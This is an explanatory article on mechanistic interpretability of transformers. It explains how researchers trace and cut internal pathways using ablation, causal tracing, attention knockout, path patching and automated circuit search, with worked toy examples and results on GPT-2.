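# Tracing and cutting the pathways that carry unwanted information through transformers

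## How information moves through a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most present-day language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and gives a score to every word or word fragment that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside such networks, whereas behavioural testing looks only at their inputs and outputs. Much interpretability research traces how information travels through a network. If a model completes a sentence with the right name, or with an insult, some chain of internal parts carried the information that led to that completion. Researchers try to find that chain and, if the behaviour is bad, interrupt it.

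Researchers developed many of the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. New papers still use it. It is tiny by the standards of 2026, which appeals to researchers because they can test every part in turn.

### From tokens to logits

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) by adding a vector for the token itself to a vector for its position. The result is the starting value of the *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this stream, and later layers read from it. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has 12 attention heads that work in parallel, followed by one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block.

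Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the position it writes to, and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives, and the weights add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that this involves two separate operations. Queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while values and the output matrix determine what it takes and what it writes.

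An MLP block works on one position at a time. In GPT-2 small it contains 3,072 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function to it, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector that it adds to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a rough division of labour in which heads route and combine information, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

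After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into one number, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one.

### A sum that every component reads

Layers only ever add to the stream, and this is what makes tracing feasible. Write $h_0$ for the embedding and $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$. Then, as Barez and colleagues set it out,

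$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ is itself the sum of the outputs of the heads in layer $k$. So a head in layer 9 does not take its input from layer 8 in any special sense. Its input is a sum of 105 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 96 heads and the outputs of 8 MLP blocks. A researcher can change one of those terms and leave the other 104 alone.

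Information stays in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it by writing its negative, so components far apart can communicate directly. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do cancel information this way. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested every channel by which the output of one GPT-2 head could reach the query, key or value input of a later one. It selected 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates as real links, and the typical link spanned five layers.

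The logits have the same additive structure, so each one is a sum of signed contributions from every component. These contributions cancel heavily. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured this in 18 models and found that the contributions pushing against the predicted token came to a median of seven times the net result. A single prediction seems to depend on between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels when the absolute sizes of contributions are added up, but the same prediction depends on dozens when contributions are measured against the net result.

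Before a component reads the stream, however, a normalisation step rescales the whole vector. Most of that step folds into the neighbouring weights, but the remaining scaling factor depends on the full sum. Removing one large term therefore slightly changes the scale of all the others when the component reads them.

### The model as a graph

Because every component reads a sum of earlier outputs, the model can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are the components, plus the input and the output. An *edge* is the contribution of one component's output to a later component's input. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, drew GPT-2 small this way with 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. Connecting every pair would take 158 × 157 / 2 = 12,403 edges. But heads in the same layer cannot read one another's outputs, which rules out 66 pairs in each of the 12 layers,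 or 792 in all, and leaves 11,611 edges.

The number of edges depends on how the graph is drawn as well as on the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) treats the heads of a layer as sharing a single input, which gives 2,041 edges for GPT-2, and uses 43,993 for Qwen3-4B, a newer model with about four billion parameters. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, which gives 32,491 edges for GPT-2. Using separate nodes for every token position raises the total much further. On one set of short prompts, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. A claim that a behaviour depends on 1% of the edges therefore means little unless the reader knows which graph was used.

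A *path* is a chain of edges from the input, or from a chosen starting point inside the model, to the output. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can run through one of 12 heads or bypass them all (13 choices), then run through the MLP block or bypass it (2 choices). With 26 options per layer and 12 layers, there are $26^{12}$, or about $10^{17}$, paths, without counting token positions. That is too many to test one by one, but *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work on residual networks in which a small set of fairly short paths often contributes most of the effect.

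A *circuit* is a set of components and edges that a researcher claims is enough to produce a behaviour, based on experiments with a particular collection of prompts.

### Features

Heads and neurons are convenient units to study because they are built into the architecture, but they are poor units of meaning. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in a model's activations that represent something, such as "this text is in French". Each direction is a fixed combination of many neurons, and a feature is strong on a given input when the activation vector extends far along its direction.

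The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which a single number stores two features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and seldom 1, and the stored number is the first minus the second. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are active, which is rare. A purely linear decoder can never explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Two dimensions have room for three features, at 120 degrees to one another. If only one is active, the same sign-based method recovers it exactly. If all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from all three being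 absent.

Neurons can also look polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will look polysemantic even though the features don't overlap. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Under either explanation, switching off one neuron to remove a behaviour removes part of several features at once.

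The standard tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a list $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder $D$ holds one direction per feature. Training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original activation. The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. This penalty also shrinks the strengths of features that are plainly present, which several newer variants aim to correct. A *transcoder* also uses sparse features, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. A *cross-layer transcoder* does the same and writes to several later layers.

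To label a feature, researchers look for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. But a label that fits is weak evidence that the model uses the feature. According to Shi and colleagues, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activation along it and observe the output.

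### Indirect objects and the logit difference

The best-known test case in this field is a grammar task called *indirect object identification*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule solves the task: list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and give the one that remains. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

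A convenient measure of performance on this task is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Differences between logits correspond to ratios between probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1. The right name was more probable than the other name in 99.3% of cases. Its average probability was only 49%, since a sentence like this can also continue with "the" or "a". The logit difference measures only the choice between the two names, so it is unaffected by these other continuations and by any component that raises or lowers both names' logits equally.

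Researchers can find the parts that carry this choice by comparing a *reference prompt* with a *counterfactual prompt*, a matched input that differs in the one fact under study. Wang and colleagues made their counterfactuals by putting three unrelated names into the same template, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The prompt has the same grammar and still contains names, but no name occurs twice, so nothing singles out an answer.

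### Ablation, with a network small enough to check by hand

*Ablation* means replacing a signal inside the model, so that whatever it carried about the current input no longer gets through. The signal may be the whole output of a component. It may also be a single edge, in which case only one later component sees the replacement. There are three common choices of what to put in:

- zero;
- the signal's average over some set of prompts;
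- the value the signal takes on another prompt, known as resampling.

Zero is an arbitrary value to the rest of the model, even though it seems the natural way to express absence. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on the average output of an earlier one as a constant background, which zero removes along with the information. They used averages over the three-name prompts instead. These averages keep what all those prompts share, for instance that a head is passing on a name, but drop which name it is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the warning about zero but still uses zero for its main experiments, then reruns them with averages as a check.

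Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. It can cause harm by *deletion*, because it removes information the model needed, or by *spoofing*, because the replacement carries false information. A value from another prompt may lead later components to treat the input as that other prompt. It may also conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce a state that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know what a component contributes is trying to measure the effect of deletion, but usually measures some of both.

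The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a toy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain their method on a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, in which each layer adds its output to its input:

$$A = x + f_0(x), \qquad \text{output} = f_1(A) + A$$

Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(A) = A^2$, so the output is $A^2 + A$. The reference input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. On the reference input, $f_0$ gives 2, $A$ is 3, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. On the counterfactual input, all of these values are 0. The network has four paths from input to output: through neither layer, through $f_0$ alone, through $f_1$ alone, and through both.

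When we ablate $f_0$ on the reference input, its apparent importance depends on the value we replace it with. Replacing it with zero lowers $A$ to 1 and the output to 2. Replacing it with its average over the two inputs, which is 1, makes $A$ equal to 2 and the output 6. Resampling from the counterfactual input gives the same result as zero, because $f_0(0) = 0$. Resampling from an input of 2 inserts a 4 and raises the output from 12 to 30. The change in output therefore ranges from a loss of 10 to a gain of 18.

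Even with the replacement fixed, the effects of single components do not add up to the total output. Resampling $f_0$ from the counterfactual lowers the output by 10. Resampling $f_1$ instead leaves only $A$, which is 3, and lowers the output by 9. These effects sum to 19, although the original output was only 12, because part of what $f_0$ contributes travels through $f_1$ and both experiments count that part in full. Separating the routes requires *path patching*, which replaces a signal only along chosen paths and keeps the original values on the others.

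### Finding, stopping and deleting

People turn to these tools for three different purposes, and success at one of them is no guarantee of success at another.

One purpose of tracing is what Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call localization, which means finding which parts of the network matter for a behaviour on a given set of inputs, without having to explain what those parts compute. The result is usually a circuit, a set of parts sufficient to produce the behaviour.

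To stop a behaviour, one makes a *cut*, which means replacing the signal in a set of edges, components or directions so that the behaviour fails. Li and colleagues picture a circuit as running vertically through the graph, from input to output, and a cut as running horizontally across it. A good cut breaks the target behaviour and leaves unrelated ones intact. Knowing a circuit helps less in finding a cut than one might expect. In an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them is enough to reproduce the output, so a search for a small sufficient set can stop there and never list the rest. Hase and colleagues found a similar limit in real language models in 2023. As *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) recounts, they found that knowing where tracing locates a fact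 does not help in choosing which layer to edit.

Deleting the underlying information is harder still. Cutting an edge blocks a route but leaves the information where it was. If we cut the edges that bring "Mary" to the end of the sentence, the model may no longer give the right answer, but the name is still in the residual stream at its own position, where any other component can read it. Li and colleagues aim to break behaviours, and they contrast this with work on erasing information. One erasure method trains a linear readout to recover a fact from the activations, removes the direction the readout relied on, and repeats with a new readout.

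## Testing whether a given path matters

Interpretability researchers took their definition of a path's effect from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. In medicine, as in the toy network where the effects of single layers did not add up, a cause can act by several routes at once, and a plain experiment measures only their combined effect.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

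*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) uses the example of a birth-control pill that may directly raise the risk of blood clots. The pill also lowers the risk indirectly, because it prevents pregnancy, which encourages clots. A trial that compares women with and without the pill measures only the *total effect*, which could be close to zero even if both effects are strong.

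To separate the routes, write $r$ for the reference input, $c$ for the counterfactual input and $M$ for a *mediator*, an intermediate variable that lies on some of the routes (pregnancy, or an attention head). Let $Y(r, M(c))$ be the output when the input is $r$ but $M$ has the value it would have had under $c$. Measured as drops from the reference output, the three effects are

$$\text{total} = Y(r) - Y(c), \quad \text{direct} = Y(r) - Y(c, M(r)), \quad \text{indirect} = Y(r) - Y(r, M(c))$$

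In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in a nonlinear system they may not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. If the patient starts out untreated, giving the drug without aspirin achieves nothing, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the patient recovers when treated. If the patient starts out treated, taking away either the drug or the aspirin undoes the whole recovery, so the direct and indirect effects each equal the total.

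A *path-specific effect* extends this to any chosen route. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, describes it roughly as how much a change in the cause would change the outcome if the change travelled only along that path. Pearl's construction works on edges. Every variable is a function of its inputs. Inputs that arrive along the chosen edges get their new values, and all other inputs keep their reference values. Suppose $x$ affects $z$, both affect $w$, and $z$ and $w$ affect the output $y$. To isolate the route from $x$ through $z$ and then $w$ to $y$, compute

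$$z = f_Z(c), \qquad w = f_W(z, r), \qquad y = f_Y(z_r, w)$$

where $z_r = f_Z(r)$ is the reference value of $z$. Holding $z$ or $w$ constant would not work, since both have to vary for the change to get through.

### The recanting witness

In this construction, the function for $w$ uses the new value of $z$, while the function for $y$ uses the old one. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. More exactly, it is a variable that the cause reaches along a chosen path, and from which both a chosen path and an excluded path lead to the outcome.

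Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which in their model can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients with pneumonia take antibiotics, and patients with headaches take painkillers. A doctor might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as often as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it must have the value it takes with AZT when it affects survival directly, but the value it takes without AZT when it determines antibiotic use. The same question about painkillers doesn't have this problem, because headaches in this model affect survival only through painkillers.

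Avin and colleagues proved that no set of controlled experiments can determine an effect that has a recanting witness. Without one, experiments can determine the effect, provided that no hidden cause influences two of the variables. The core of the proof can be shown with a drug, a symptom and three equally common types of patient. In one world, the first type has the symptom only with the drug, and the other two have it only without the drug. In another world, the first type always has the symptom, the second has it only without the drug, and the third never has it. Trials give identical results in both worlds: two thirds of untreated patients have the symptom, and one third of treated patients do. But the drug causes the symptom in a third of all patients in the first world and in none in the second. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness likewise depends on what would happen to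 the same patient both with and without the drug.

Pearl says the difficulty arises because researchers can seldom test the same person under both conditions. With a neural network, they can run the model on both prompts, store every activation and choose which version each later component receives. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a 2024 survey, notes that researchers can also treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, so there are no hidden causes. They can therefore compute any path-specific effect directly.

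The measured effect of a single path is harder to interpret. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component, because it carries earlier outputs both into the component and around it. An experiment that isolates one path therefore puts the model into a hybrid state, where one component receives a head's output from the sentence about Mary and another receives the same head's output from the sentence about Anna. Ordinary text may never produce such a state. The measured effect is exact for the hybrid, but it depends on what all the other paths were carrying.

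### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to find the internal states that carry a fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. It completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store all its activations.
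2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one stored state, at one token position and one layer. Later layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of the restored state is the rise in probability from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which applies causal tracing to a different family of language models, reports the recovery as a percentage of the probability lost. On that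 scale, the two averages give about 47%.

A residual-stream state includes everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so this result does not show which components supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues repeated the test, restoring only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. One layer's output is usually too small to have much effect, so they restored several neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6.

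Meng and colleagues also ran a path-specific version, in which they restored a clean state at the subject's last token but held the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs, so the restored information could travel only along paths that avoid those blocks. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention blocks to their corrupted outputs instead produced no such contrast. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

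That conclusion does not hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP blocks at the same position. It also argues that the path-specific test leaves too much of attention's influence in place, and blocks each module's output directly instead. Researchers still use causal tracing in its original role. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose the layers whose MLP blocks are changed to make a model forget dangerous or copyrighted material. Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the tracing was right.

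Noise has its own problem as a counterfactual because it removes more than the fact under study. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed this when looking for the heads in GPT-2 small that use the value of the first number in prompts such as "The organization estimates that 20-", which the model completes with a number about 88% of the time. The probability of a numerical completion fell to 27% when they gave all heads inputs from a prompt with noise in place of the number, but stayed at 88% when they used a prompt with a different number. The noise had also removed the information that a number was there, so the test picked out heads that seem only to recognise numbers as well.

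### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves between token positions, whereas causal tracing shows where it is located. Attention is the only route between positions, so they blocked chosen positions from attending to others. Their method, *attention knockout*, sets the query-key match score for a chosen pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The attention weight between them becomes exactly zero, and the other weights increase so that the total is still one.

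Geva and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 XL and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 factual prompts per model that the model already completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They blocked the last position from reading the subject, "Beats Music", over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. So the last position seems to collect the relation first and the subject afterwards.

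A lot of information about the subject has built up at its last token by the time that information moves. Geva and colleagues applied the model's own output layer to the state at that token and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, close to half of them were words that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Early MLP blocks supplied most of this information, and in about 70% of cases attention heads then extracted the right attribute from it. In this account, MLP blocks are still important, as they are in Meng and colleagues' account, but they do their work in lower layers, and attention does more than copy a finished answer.

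A large drop after a knockout is good evidence that information passed through the blocked connection. A small drop is harder to interpret, because information about the subject may already have moved to another position in earlier layers, and the last position can still read it from there. Knockout also blocks everything that moves between two positions, so it cannot separate the effect of losing the fact from the effect of losing other information.

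### Path patching in four forward passes

To test whether one component passes information to another, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their study of indirect objects. They chose a *sender*, always an attention head, and one or more *receivers*. A receiver could be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream that the model turns into logits. Each test takes four runs of the model, or forward passes:

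1. Run the counterfactual prompt, with its three unrelated names, and store the activations.
2. Run the reference prompt, about Mary and John, and store the activations.
3. Run the reference prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its counterfactual value. Freeze every other attention head at its stored reference output, but recompute the MLP blocks and normalisation steps. Record what each receiver would now get as its input.
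4. Run the reference prompt once more with the sender back to normal. Replace only the receivers' inputs, using the values from the third pass, and recompute everything that follows. Measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in the third pass stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. In the fourth pass, the rest of the model responds to the receiver's altered input, while every other component that reads the sender still gets the sender's original output. The third pass recomputes the MLP blocks, so a "direct" path in this method can still run through any number of them. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

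Wang and colleagues traced backwards from the logits. They first found three heads whose direct path to the output strongly raised the logit difference, and two whose direct path lowered it. The first three mostly attend to "Mary" and copy the name, so they called them *name mover* heads. They then tested which heads affect the name movers' queries, and found four that steer the name movers away from "John" (*S-inhibition* heads, with S for subject). Those four rely in turn on heads that detect the repeated name. In each round, the researchers looked for senders to the receivers they had already identified. This takes many experiments and a good deal of human judgement, and later researchers automated much of the search.

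### Giving every path its own input

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of paths. Wherever two parts of a network read the same intermediate result, they copy the whole computation that produced it, so that each reader has its own version. They repeat this until every path from input to output starts from a separate copy of the input. For the two-layer toy network from the previous section, the expanded form is

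$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

When all four places hold the same number, this is the original network. You can cut one path by setting its copy to the counterfactual input and leaving the rest unchanged. The number of copies grows exponentially with depth, but all the cut paths share one counterfactual input, so software can compute repeated terms once and reuse them.

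A *hypothesis* in this framework is a claim that certain paths matter and the others do not. To test it, the researcher feeds the reference input to the paths that supposedly matter and the counterfactual input to the rest, then checks how far the output moves. The *average unexplained effect* is the average size of that movement over many pairs of inputs. Dividing it by the average movement when every path gets the counterfactual input gives

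$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average unexplained effect}}{\text{average total effect}}$$

A hypothesis that no path matters scores 0%, and one that includes every path scores 100%. The score falls below zero when cutting the supposedly unimportant paths moves the output further than cutting every path does. The formula measures the size of each error before averaging, so a loss on one prompt cannot cancel a gain on another. But a good average can hide large errors on a few inputs, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the largest error instead where rare failures matter.

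The toy has $f_0(x) = 2x$, $f_1(A) = A^2$, a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. Its results for a single pair of inputs are:

| Paths given the counterfactual input | Output | Drop | Proportion explained by the remaining paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Through $f_0$ into $f_1$ | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Straight from the input into $f_1$ | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Both of these | 3 | 9 | 25% |
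| All four paths | 0 | 12 | 0% |

Cutting the first path lowers the output by 8 and cutting the second lowers it by 5, but cutting both lowers it by 9, not 13. The reason is the square. The two paths bring 2 and 1 into $f_1$, which computes

$$(2 + 1)^2 = 2^2 + 1^2 + 2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4 + 1 + 4$$

The last 4 requires both paths, so cutting either one removes it, and each separate experiment counts it in full. Path patching separates routes that single-component ablation measures together, but it can't divide an effect that two routes produce jointly.

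Paths can also cancel each other out. If $f_0(x)$ were $-x$, cutting either the path through $f_0$ to the output or the direct path from the input would have a large effect, but cutting both would have none. Ranking paths by their separate effects would put both near the top.

### The induction-head test

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their method on a well-known explanation of how models repeat patterns. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 predicts "athan", because "N" was followed by "athan" earlier. Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. A *previous-token head* in an early layer records at the position of "athan" that the previous token was "N". Then an *induction head* in a later layer, working at the second "N", attends to the position with that record and copies its token.

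The test model had two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues translated the explanation into three claims about what the two induction heads read:

- their values depend only on the token at the position they copy from;
- their queries depend only on the current token;
- their keys depend only on the previous-token head.

They tested the claims on 100,000 text samples by measuring how much the model's loss on the actual next token changed. A claim scored 0% if it did as badly as assuming that the induction heads have no effect, and 100% if the loss stayed the same on every example.

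The claims explained 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% separately, but 28.2% together. The simple account correctly describes part of the mechanism but leaves out most of what the induction heads do.

The first correction added paths through several first-layer heads that attend largely to their own position. Their output is another version of the current token, which the induction heads could have learned to use. These extra paths raised the value claim to 86.2% and the query claim to 72.6%. The key claim also gained paths but barely changed, at 55.8%. The position-aware account as a whole explained 48.6%.

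The weak key result suggested that the heads were using tokens from further back. Letting the hypothesis match runs of up to three tokens brought the score to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at individual passages to see where the cut model did worse than the original. It did badly on names that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about music festivals. They proposed that one of the two induction heads also attends to any earlier token that tends to recur, whatever came before it. Adding the paths for this behavior to the hypothesis raised the score to 73.5%.

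So about a quarter of the effect remained unexplained, even though the model had only two layers and the mechanism was probably the best understood in the field at the time. In this test, the method worked as intended, since each low score pointed to missing paths and adding paths improved the result. But the researchers chose those additions after seeing where the previous version had failed, and their final account is much more complicated than the one they started with.

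### Noising and denoising

There are two ways to run a patching experiment on the same pair of prompts. *Noising* starts from the reference run and inserts a counterfactual value, to see whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* starts from the counterfactual run and restores a reference value, to see whether the behaviour comes back. Causal tracing is a form of denoising, and Wang and colleagues' path patching is a form of noising. The two methods can give different answers.

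Suppose two components, A and B, each send a 1 on the reference prompt and a 0 on the counterfactual. In an AND arrangement the output is 1 only if both send a 1, while in an OR arrangement one is enough.

| Arrangement | Reference output | After noising A | Counterfactual output | After denoising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND case, noising A shows that it is essential, while denoising A has no effect. Pearl's patient, who needs both the drug and aspirin, is an AND case. In the OR case, noising A has no effect, because B still produces the behaviour, while denoising A shows that it is sufficient. Cutting one branch is therefore enough to stop a behaviour in the AND case, but in the OR case every branch must be cut, and noising the branches one at a time will make each of them seem unimportant.

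Vaidvanathan and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) with the AND and OR explanation, and themselves give a general formula for the gap. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an *interaction*:

$$\text{interaction} = Y(r) - Y(c, M(r)) - Y(r, M(c)) + Y(c)$$

The interaction is +1 for the AND and −1 for the OR. In the toy network, noising $f_0$ lowers the output from 12 to 2, a loss of 10, and denoising it raises the output from 0 to 6. The interaction is therefore 10 − 6 = 4, the same joint term as before. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that its size depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the rest of the network curves over that range. If the rest of the network is linear there, the interaction is zero.

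They measured the effects of noising and denoising each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts. One name mover head, the tenth head in the tenth layer, had the largest denoising effect. Restoring it in the three-name prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58, but noising it in the normal prompt lowered the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest noising effect. This is roughly the OR pattern, partly because other heads take over when a name mover fails. The nine heads that Wang and colleagues had linked to detecting the repeated name showed the reverse. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads for noising, but only one did for denoising. The three-name prompt contains no repeated name for a restored detector to work with.

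However, the sign of the interaction alone does not identify the arrangement. Both the two heads that push against the right answer and the repeated-name detectors have positive interactions, but the two groups play quite different roles. Telling such cases apart requires ablating heads in pairs or groups.

How much the two methods disagree depends heavily on the counterfactual. On a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads correlated at 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new names. With three new names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15.

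A counterfactual can be too close to the reference to reveal every head that matters. Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so the heads that detect repetition do much the same thing in both prompts. With that counterfactual, noising would leave all four of the circuit's induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when the counterfactual contains three new names instead.

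## Searching for the circuit behind a behaviour

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit by hand, deciding after each round which heads to test next. Automated search replaces those decisions with an algorithm.

### The cost of testing every edge

Measuring an edge's exact effect by ablating it takes one forward pass per prompt, once the activations for both prompts are in memory. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (counting query, key and value inputs separately), so a set of 200 prompts needs about 6.5 million passes. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, counted 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion parameters. The same test on that model would need about 775 million passes, each using more than a hundred times as much compute.

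Even a complete set of such tests would measure each edge only while all the others are intact. As the toy network showed, two edges can have a joint effect that testing each one separately does not correctly reveal. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so testing every pair as well is infeasible. Every practical search either skips most of the tests or estimates their results.

### Greedy pruning

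Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) in 2023. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a threshold and a measure of how far the pruned model's output is from the original. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between their next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two are identical.
2. Take the component nearest the output and replace one of its incoming edges with the counterfactual value.
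3. If the divergence rises by less than the threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat for the other incoming edges, then move to the next component down. If a component has no outgoing edges left, skip it.

Skipping components saves a lot of computation. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) ran ACDC on ten behaviours in GPT-2 small, using 20 prompt pairs for each, and needed between 3,401 and 19,940 passes per behaviour. That is still slow, and the number of steps grows with the number of edges. Bhaskar and colleagues consider the method impractical for models with billions of parameters or for more than a few hundred examples.

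ACDC is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.0009 would all pass a threshold of 0.001 and together raise it by 0.9. The result also depends on the order of the tests. In the OR arrangement from the previous section, where either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour, but if someone cuts only that circuit, the first component can still produce it.

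### Estimating effects from gradients

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate. A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation in the model, and a single backward pass computes all of these slopes together. If the model were a straight line between the two prompts, the effect of a patch would be the change in the activation multiplied by the slope. *Edge attribution patching* (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023, applies this to edges. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$,

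$$\text{estimated drop} = \big(z_u(r) - z_u(c)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial\, \text{input}_v}\bigg|_{r}$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the reference prompt $r$ or the counterfactual prompt $c$, and $Y$ is the measure of behaviour, such as the logit difference.

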